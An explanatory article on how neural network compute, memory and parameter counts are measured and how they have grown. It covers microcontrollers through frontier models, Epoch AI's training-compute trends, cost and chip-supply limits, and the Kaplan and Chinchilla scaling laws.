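# Growth of compute and parameter counts in neural networks, from microcontrollers to frontier models

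## What is counted: parameters, operations and memory

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a second of sound or a typed sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding a large set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer sets the parameters during training by running the network on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Inference is the use of the finished network on new inputs, and it normally leaves the parameters unchanged. Developers usually train networks in data centers, but inference can also run on a phone, a robot or a battery-powered sensor.

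Neural networks now in use differ in size by a factor of tens of millions. MLCommons, an industry group, publishes standard tests for very small devices, one of which uses a network of 38,600 parameters to detect spoken keywords. The language model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its announcement (Kimi, 2026). That is 28 million times as many as a network of 100,000 parameters. If the smaller network stores each parameter in one byte, Kimi K3 needs only about 14 million times as much memory for its parameters, because its four-bit weights take half a byte each.

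### Operations

The usual unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Language models read and write text in tokens, a token being often a word or part of one. For every token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by a number that comes from the input, and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter:

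operations per token in inference ≈ 2 × N

N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses to process a given token. A model with 3 billion active parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token.

Training costs three times as much per token, because a backward pass follows the forward one. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, sets out the count for a single layer with n parameters. The forward calculation takes 2n operations. Carrying the error back from the layer's output to its input takes another 2n, and working out how much each parameter contributed to the error takes 2n more. Over a whole training run this gives

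training compute C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used the same accounting. As an example, the smaller Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Six times the product is 7.2 × 10²³ operations, the figure that Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, list for it.

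Both rules are approximations that leave out some of the operations in attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of omitted operations to the rest is n ÷ (12 × d), where n is the number of tokens the model looks back over and d is its width, the number of values representing each token. With 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, typical of the time, that is about 5%. With 100,000 tokens, the same model would need about five times as many operations for the omitted part as for everything else, which is one reason some newer designs attend only to selected passages.

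The factor of six also doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. The model must first generate those attempts, which adds computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generation, a second for a reference copy of the model, and then the usual training operations. The total is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per parameter for each generated token.

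The factor of two is often far too low for image and sound networks. Many slide one small set of parameters across an entire picture or recording, so they use each parameter many times per input, and developers report the operation count separately.

### Bytes

The memory that a model's weights occupy follows from their number and format:

bytes of weights = P × b ÷ 8

P is the number of stored parameters and b is the number of bits for each. At 16 bits, a common format for language models, 3 billion parameters take 6 GB, and at 4 bits they take 1.5 GB. Reducing the bits per parameter is called quantization. On the smallest devices, it often means replacing floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025, *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*). A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, so groups of weights share a scale factor that stretches those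 values over the group's range. The scale factors add a fraction of a bit per weight.

Quantization reduces a model's accuracy. According to Patel and Singh, the loss is small when only the weights are quantized to three or four bits. It can be larger when intermediate results are also converted to coarse integer formats. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* that one such scheme on phones raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10% to 42%.

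In a dense model, P and N are the same. They differ in a mixture of experts, which stores many blocks of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B stores 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion per token, so it needs the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model and the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The weights don't all have to be in working memory at once, however. In *Millie 2*, Krause (2026) ran a 177-billion-parameter model on an iPhone with 12 GB of working memory by keeping most weights in flash storage and fetching them shortly before use. The model uses about 6.7 billion parameters per token. Its weights average 2.54 bits, including scale factors, so the formula gives 56.2 GB, close to the 56.3 GB that Krause reports.

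Besides its weights, a language model keeps in memory a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far, which grows with every token. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 0.54 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, more than the 16 GB that the weights themselves take at 16 bits. Training needs even more memory than running a model. Laskaridis, Venieris and colleagues (2022), in *The Future of Consumer Edge-AI Computing*, cite a small language model that takes over 8 GB to train on a device and a sixteenth of that to run.

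### Why memory sets the speed on a device

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory. It matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the processor has to read every active weight. It cannot keep the weights close at hand between tokens: the on-chip caches that Cai and colleagues measured hold about 12 megabytes at most, and the weights fill gigabytes. For a single user this gives a ceiling:

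tokens per second ≤ B ÷ W

Memory bandwidth limits a model to at most B/W tokens per second, where B is the bandwidth in bytes per second and W is the number of bytes of active weights. A model with 3 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each has 1.5 GB of weights, so a phone with 60 GB/s of bandwidth would generate at most 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 tokens per second.

Arithmetic speed alone would allow far more tokens per second. Cai and colleagues measured about 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second on the neural processing unit (NPU) of a 2024 phone, a circuit built to run neural networks. At 6 billion operations per token, that is enough for about 2,700 tokens per second. Memory limits the rate because the model does few operations per byte read. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and is used in two operations, which gives 4 operations per byte. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that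 an ordinary desktop processor, which does roughly 1 trillion operations per second and reads 50 GB/s, needs 20 operations per byte to stay busy. At 4 operations per byte, it is idle about four-fifths of the time. The phone's NPU would need about 400 operations per byte, since Cai and colleagues found that it could read only 40 GB/s directly from main memory.

Memory accesses also use more than 100 times as much energy as the computation, according to Laskaridis and colleagues, so a faster arithmetic unit would do little to extend battery life.

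Using each weight for several tokens per read eases this bottleneck. This happens when a model reads a prompt, because all the tokens are available at the start and can be processed together. On the same 2024 phone, a 4-bit Llama model with 3 billion parameters read prompts at up to 656 tokens per second and wrote at up to 27. Data centers get the same benefit by serving many users at once. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an A100, a data-center accelerator, could write on the order of 10,000 tokens per second with a 16-bit, 7-billion-parameter model if arithmetic were the only limit, but about 145 for one user. Processing many requests together recovers much of the difference. A phone or robot normally has one user, so it has no other users' requests to combine.

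Real speeds fall short of the ceiling, and the gap depends on the hardware. The 2024 phone's 27 tokens per second is about two-thirds of the 40 in the worked example, and the two newest phones in the study reached about 30. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports 63% of the ceiling for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090 graphics card. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) compared four data-center cards on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The slowest, an L4 with 300 GB/s, reached 81% of its ceiling, while the fastest, an H100 with 3,350 GB/s, reached only 27%. Chen suspected that the cause was the fixed time the host computer takes to launch each small step of the calculation, which takes up a larger share of the total time when memory reads are fast. To test this, Chen recorded the steps once and replayed them as a block. The H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by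 3%, which supports the explanation, but most of the H100's shortfall remained.

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 raises the ceiling on generation speed fourfold. In Patel and Singh's comparison, two generations of data-center accelerators raised it by about as much. Achieving this gain requires software that can read the compressed weights efficiently. On the L4, one 4-bit software package cut the time per token from 62 to 45 milliseconds and another cut it to 17.

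### TOPS

Makers of embedded chips, which go into products such as cameras, cars and robots, tend to advertise a different number, TOPS (trillions of operations per second). It describes peak arithmetic speed at a stated number format. The phone NPU above does 16 TOPS with 8-bit integers but about 8 with 16-bit floating-point numbers. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) lists further distortions in a related figure, TOPS per watt. Some tests count operations on zeros, which use very little energy, and others feed the chip large batches of inputs that keep it busier than a real product would.

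TOPS is a poor guide to delivered speed. In *eIQ Neutron* (2025), a commercial chip with a peak of 11 TOPS did no better on two image-recognition networks than a chip with a peak of 4. The paper presents a rival design and the test covers only two networks, but the phone measurements point the same way. The phone's NPU has about 40 times the peak arithmetic rate of its general-purpose processor, yet it generated text with the 3-billion-parameter Llama at 11 tokens per second, compared with the processor's 27. Bandwidth is the first figure to check for a language model on a device, though arithmetic matters more for image networks and for reading long prompts.

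### The range of hardware

Power and memory separate the classes of hardware more clearly than any speed rating. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) similarly sorts processors by peak power and peak performance, because together they show what kind of product a chip suits. The phone row below includes the maximum bandwidth of a current flagship chip, taken from Notebookcheck's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5*. The row for cars and robots describes add-in accelerators from *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026), not complete vehicle computers. The data-center row is an estimate for 64 accelerators of 80 GB each, because 64 is the smallest group that Kimi recommends for Kimi K3.

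| Scale | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | A few to several hundred kilobytes, plus flash storage usually under 1 MB | Working memory is on the chip | Under 50 milliwatts | Somvanshi and colleagues; MLCommons |
| Phone | 12–16 GB, shared with other apps | 57–60 GB/s measured, up to 85 GB/s nominal | 1–10 watts | Krause; Cai and colleagues; Notebookcheck; Patel and Singh |
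| Car or robot | 4–16 GB | 68–200 GB/s | 8–45 watts | *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* |
| Single graphics card | 24–80 GB | 300–3,350 GB/s | Often hundreds of watts | Chen; Patel and Singh |
| Data center (one group of 64 accelerators) | About 5 terabytes | About 3,000–8,000 GB/s for each accelerator | Tens of kilowatts | Kimi; Patel and Singh |

A phone has tens of thousands of times as much working memory as a microcontroller, while a large graphics card has only about five times as much as a phone. Techniques that fit a graphics card's model onto a phone are therefore usually not enough to fit it onto a microcontroller.

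### Growth rates

Studies of these quantities state growth in several ways, and the conversions are short. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log g

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of g = 2^(12 ÷ T) a year, so one that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. When a source gives only starting and ending values, the yearly factor is the total growth factor raised to the power of one over the number of years. For example, a thousandfold rise over five years is a factor of about 4 a year.

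| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1.2 (20%) | 46 months | 0.08 | ×2.5 |
| ×1.5 (50%) | 21 months | 0.18 | ×7.6 |
| ×2 | 12 months | 0.30 | ×32 |
| ×3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | ×243 |
| ×4 | 6 months | 0.60 | ×1,024 |
| ×5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | ×3,125 |

Small differences in the yearly growth factor compound into large ones over the life of a product. With an estimate of "four to five times a year", the high end is about three times the low end after five years.

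## Growth in the compute used to train frontier models

GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 1,600 times as many. Between the two models, training compute grew about 4.2× a year. Both estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose public database covers more than 3,700 models. Using many models instead of two, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

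### Estimating training compute

Few developers publish the number of operations in a training run, so researchers reconstruct it. If they know the model's size and the amount of training data, they can use the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, or count the operations per image or per second of sound. If they know only the hardware, they use

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training × utilization

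OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* estimates the compute used to train AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, in two ways. The first multiplies the chips' peak speed by the training time and by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, often about a third. AlexNet was trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations per second, which gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations at 33% utilization. The second method counts operations directly. It multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes through them, 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, two operations per multiply-add and a factor of three for training, which gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷. The methods do not always agree so well, and OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

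Outsiders know neither the size nor the hardware of many closed models, so Epoch AI infers their compute from benchmark scores, by comparison with models of known compute. In a test on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI gives two different figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a list of models above 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ in its table of notable models. Errors of this size matter little to a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, provided they are not all in the same direction.

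### Successive measurements

Researchers measure growth in training compute by plotting the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fitting a straight line. The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Estimates of this rate differ mostly because researchers include different models and start the fit at different dates.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis of 15 well-known systems found that training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year. A 2019 addendum extended the analysis back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years before 2012, close to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

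The 300,000-fold figure depends heavily on its last data point, AlphaGo Zero. It implies that training the program took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, whereas Epoch AI's table now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, more than 200 times less. AlphaGo Zero used most of its computation to simulate the games it trained on, so the two figures may differ in whether they count those games. With the lower figure, the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would be about 1,400-fold and the doubling time about six months.

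Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled data on 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022 and divided them into three eras. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months after that. In late 2015 a separate group of large models appeared, beginning with an early version of AlphaGo. Their training compute started two to three orders of magnitude above that of other models and doubled about every 10 months.

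This division could explain why earlier studies conflicted. Alex Lyzhov had argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues thought both Lyzhov and OpenAI had fitted a single trend to two different groups of models. But the evidence for a separate large-scale trend was thin. The main fit included only 16 large-scale models, which the researchers chose by intuition and then justified with a statistical test.

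Epoch AI later dropped the distinction. Using data up to May 2024, it defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, and tested how much the estimated growth rate depended on such choices. Across all notable language models since mid-2017, compute grew 9.5× a year. Much of that growth occurred because language models began small and reached the scale of the largest game-playing systems around 2020, after which compute for the ten largest grew about 5× a year. The two big AlphaGo models of 2017 also affect the trend for frontier models. They used far more compute than other models of the time, so including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

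| Models | Period | Growth per year (interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | ×11.5 | OpenAI |
| 19 early systems | 1952–2010 | ×1.5 (1.3–1.6) | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 72 regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | ×4.3 (2.5–6.9) | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | ×2.3 (1.6–3.0) | Sevilla and colleagues |
| All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | ×4.1 (3.7–4.6) | Epoch AI |
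| Ten largest at release | 2010–May 2024 | ×5.3 (4.9–5.7) | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo models | 2018–May 2024 | ×4.2 (3.6–4.9) | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest, with them | 2018–May 2024 | ×3.3 (2.8–4.1) | Epoch AI |
| All notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | ×9.5 (7.4–12.2) | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | ×5.0 (3.1–7.3) | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew four to five times a year, and checked the figure by projecting forward from GPT-3. At 4× a year, the largest model by March 2023 would have used 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 5× it would have used 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. The check is partly circular, because the data behind the four-to-five range included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2× a year for notable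 models and 6.9× for frontier ones. Projecting from GPT-3 at those rates gives 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninefold difference after less than three years.

### Current figures and the largest known run

Epoch AI now gives a headline growth rate of 4.4× a year for the compute used to train notable models since 2010. The results table on the same page gives 4.7×, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2, based on 428 models. Over 15 years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of 2.7. Publication date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, because notable models from the same period differ widely in training compute. The entries for mid-2025 include a weather model that took about 10²² operations to train and Grok 4, which took 50,000 times as many.

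The growth rate for frontier language models is more useful for following the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts it at 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The dashboard also reports a total rise of about 10,000-fold among the five largest models. At 5× a year, that rise takes 5.7 years, which suggests the fitted line ends around late 2025.

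Grok 4's training run remained the largest known in that 2026 summary, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch gives no uncertainty interval for this estimate. Its two estimates for the preceding model, Grok 3, are 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 4.6 × 10²⁶. Given the general accuracy of such estimates, an error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising.

Larger runs have probably taken place since, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. If the trend of 5× a year continued, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, ten times Grok 4. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, could come close to that. It has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a three-month run on the whole site at a third of peak speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁷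 operations.

### What the growth consists of

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. These factors multiply, so their contributions add up only as logarithms. Each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor.

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor in training compute for frontier models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and training time 1.53×. Multiplied together, these rates give 3.6× a year, which is below the 4.2× that Epoch measured directly because Epoch lacked data on some of the factors for many models. Epoch's statement that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth comes from training time's 33% share of the combined growth, measured in logarithms.

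The share is smaller for the more recent trend of 5× a year. In a sample of 38 frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If chip speed kept growing 1.41× a year, the remaining factor is

5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.41) ≈ 2.5

| Factor | Since 2018 (10th–90th percentile) | Share of growth | Since 2020 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
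| Training time | ×1.53 (1.37–1.71) | 33% | ×1.4 | 21% |
| Speed of each chip | ×1.41 (1.36–1.48) | 27% | ×1.41 (assumed) | 21% |
| Number of chips | ×1.69 (1.50–1.91) | 41% | ×2.5 (remainder) | 58% |

Longer runs therefore account for about a fifth of the growth since 2020. Combining the ends of the two intervals gives a range of 15% to 29%, which is below a third. The estimate of a third covers a longer period and a wider set of models, with slower overall growth, so it does not apply to the 5× figure.

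The remainder also covers anything the other two factors miss, which may include better utilization. Epoch found that utilization rose about 1.1× a year, though from only 22 models. Allowing for this would reduce the estimated growth in chip numbers to about 2.3× a year.

Figures for individual training systems support the overall breakdown. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of future compute growth, and the company's site in Abilene was to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. Combined peak speed would therefore rise about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55× a year. This is close to the 3.57× that remains when the overall growth of 5× a year is divided by the 1.4× that comes from longer training runs. However, the split between chip count and chip speed differs from the overall one, with the number of chips growing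 about 2.1× a year and the speed of each about 1.7×.

### The limit on run length

Training runs cannot usefully keep getting longer. A developer who wants the best possible model by a given date can start now, or wait and use better chips and better training methods for a shorter time. Suppose that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor h each year, and that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor a. The best length for a run, in years, is then

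L = 1 ÷ ln(h × a)

Epoch AI uses 1.35 for *h* and 3 for *a*, which gives 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Its interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2× to 6× a year. Faster progress makes long runs less attractive, and the formula gives under six months when *a* is 6. At the recent growth rate, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

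If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. After five years, the largest run would be less than a fifth of the size it would have reached at 5× a year. Developers could maintain the 5× rate by increasing the number of chips per run about 3.5× a year instead of 2.5×, either at one site or across several data centers. Epoch also thinks that developers can add new chips partway through a run, so a growing budget is not in itself a reason to delay starting one.

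### Cost

Training costs are rising 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides 5× annual growth in compute by 1.4× annual improvement in hardware to get 3.57× annual growth in spending. At 3.5× a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million to about $260 billion in five years. Total investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

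The cost of the most expensive known training runs has grown more slowly than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost in inflation-adjusted dollars, using Epoch's database. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to July 2026, the record rose about tenfold, or only about 2× a year, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth in spending may have slowed, but the chart includes only runs for which Epoch has an estimate, so the same pattern would appear if the most expensive runs were undisclosed.

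In a 2022 report for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser projected the 3.4-month doubling forward and concluded that its cost would make it unsustainable. They expected researchers to rely more on efficiency and specialized methods. The rate did not last, but the compute used in the largest known training run still grew several hundredfold between the end of 2021 and mid-2025.

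Developers now have far more money to spend than they did a few years ago. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. A single training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would be a small part of such a budget, so for some years developers could increase spending on individual runs faster than their total spending.

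### Chip supply

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a surge in orders. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, which the sales figures do not yet include. The total computing power of all AI chips sold so far grew 2.6× in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate.

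Training runs that grow 5× a year will take up a rising share of the world's stock of AI chips, which grows half as fast, though the share is still small. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. At a third of peak speed, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, and Grok 4 took about 0.3% of that. The stock is large enough for many larger runs, but no single developer can use most of it, because most of the chips belong to other companies or are serving users.

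A developer's share of the world's AI compute is the tighter constraint on its growth. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about 4× a year, while the world's had grown about 3×. If the two companies started with a combined 20% and both kept growing faster than the world by that ratio, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Their growth would then have to slow toward that of total supply, unless investment in chips more than doubled every year.

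Construction time could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning and use. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but a new data center takes one to two years and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors are also likely to wait for returns on one stage before paying for the next. With these delays, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as simple extrapolation suggests.

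According to the same analysis, from September 2025, training runs could still grow 5× a year for another one to two years if developers devoted more of their chips to them. Lead times can also shrink, as when xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Since that site opened in 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. Chip sales have grown more slowly. The evidence so far does not show the predicted slowdown, though the argument concerns much larger projects than any yet completed.

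The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop current growth before 2030 if investment continues. It estimates that training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's will be possible by then, and that current growth requires runs 10,000 times the size. A 10,000-fold rise over seven years equals only 3.7× a year. Growth of 5× a year would give a 78,000-fold rise and use up most of the margin. The limit itself is uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip supply in 2030 could allow a run between 5,000 and 300,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

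## Parameter counts of the largest models

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 16 times as many as GPT-3 had in 2020, or growth of about 1.6× a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown much faster, at 5× a year. The number of parameters used for each token fell from 175 billion in GPT-3, which used all of its parameters, to 104 billion in Kimi K3.

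### The known counts

Parameter counts grew much faster before 2020 than after. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 was about 1,500 times as large two years later. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) uses a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, released in March 2023, though OpenAI has not published one. That would make GPT-4 about ten times as large as GPT-3. If sizes had kept growing at the rate between those two models, the largest would have reached about 30 trillion parameters by July 2026.

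The largest models shrank for a while. In December 2024, the two best open-weight models on a widely used quality index had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both outscored the original GPT-4. Llama 3.1, the biggest of the leading open models, had only 405 billion. All three were dense models.

Growth resumed in 2025 with mixtures of experts. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. DeepSeek followed in spring 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). When Moonshot later announced Kimi K3, it wrote that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was probably the largest for the other three.

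| Model | Release | Stored parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | All | 100% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | All | 100% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (unofficial) | Unpublished | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | All | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Spring 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
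| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

The growth rate depends heavily on which models are compared. Each rate below comes from only two models, so it has no meaningful error bar, and the two rates that involve GPT-4 use an unofficial parameter count.

| Interval | Total growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
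|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 (2 years) | ×1,500 | ×39 | 2.3 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2.75 years) | ×10 | ×2.3 | 10 months |
| GPT-4 to Kimi K3 (3.3 years) | ×1.6 | ×1.1 | About 5 years |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 (6 years) | ×16 | ×1.6 | 18 months |
| Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3 (2 years) | ×6.9 | ×2.6 | 9 months |

Open-weight models have grown quickly since 2024, but much of that growth only made up for the earlier shrinkage. The long-run growth rate of 1.6× a year also comes from comparing a closed model with an open one. If closed models larger than Kimi K3 are in use, the true rate for the frontier is higher.

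Later open releases have not exceeded Kimi K3 in parameter count. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of an updated version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a blog post (Hermes 2026, *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label*). The French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips (Franzen 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*) and released the weights in late October (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). As of July, MiniMax planned an open model with 2.7 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than Kimi K3 (Constantin 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*).

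Among closed models, the largest stated sizes come from Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok. In November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies about 3 trillion for that model. In April 2026, he said that xAI was training one model with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, but did not specify which would become Grok 5. Grok 5 was still unreleased on December 7, 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

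The deployed Grok models have not grown steadily. *Musk's Big AI Week* (Tech Times, 2026) reported in June that xAI had finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, about three times the size of its production model. That puts the production model at about 0.5 trillion parameters, a sixth of the size implied for Grok 4. Musk later gave figures of 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5 and 2 trillion for Grok 4.6 (凤凰网, *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段*, 2026). These figures, which outsiders cannot check, suggest that xAI also shrank its models for a time.

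### Why size stopped following training compute

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. A scaling law describes how a model's error depends on N and D, so developers can use it to estimate which split gives the lowest error.

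Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow as C^0.5, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed the difference partly to the training schedule, which makes adjustments to the parameters smaller toward the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run and judged the effect of less text from readings taken partway through. The adjustments were still large at those points, so training on less text looked less effective than it is. This contributed to the 2020 conclusion that extra compute should go mostly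 into larger models.

To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and did better on almost every test. Their law became known as the Chinchilla scaling law.

The two laws give very different models for a large budget. Suppose a developer has 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 100 times what GPT-3 took. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. Scaling up from there by the Kaplan law gives

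N = 175 billion × 100^0.73 ≈ 5 trillion parameters

D = 300 billion × 100^0.27 ≈ 1 trillion tokens

Under the Chinchilla law, D = 20 × N, so C = 6 × N × 20 × N = 120 × N², and

N = √(3.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 120) ≈ 510 billion parameters

D = 20 × N ≈ 10 trillion tokens

The same compute can train a model a tenth of the size on ten times as much text. By the Chinchilla law, GPT-3 should have had about 51 billion parameters for its training compute.

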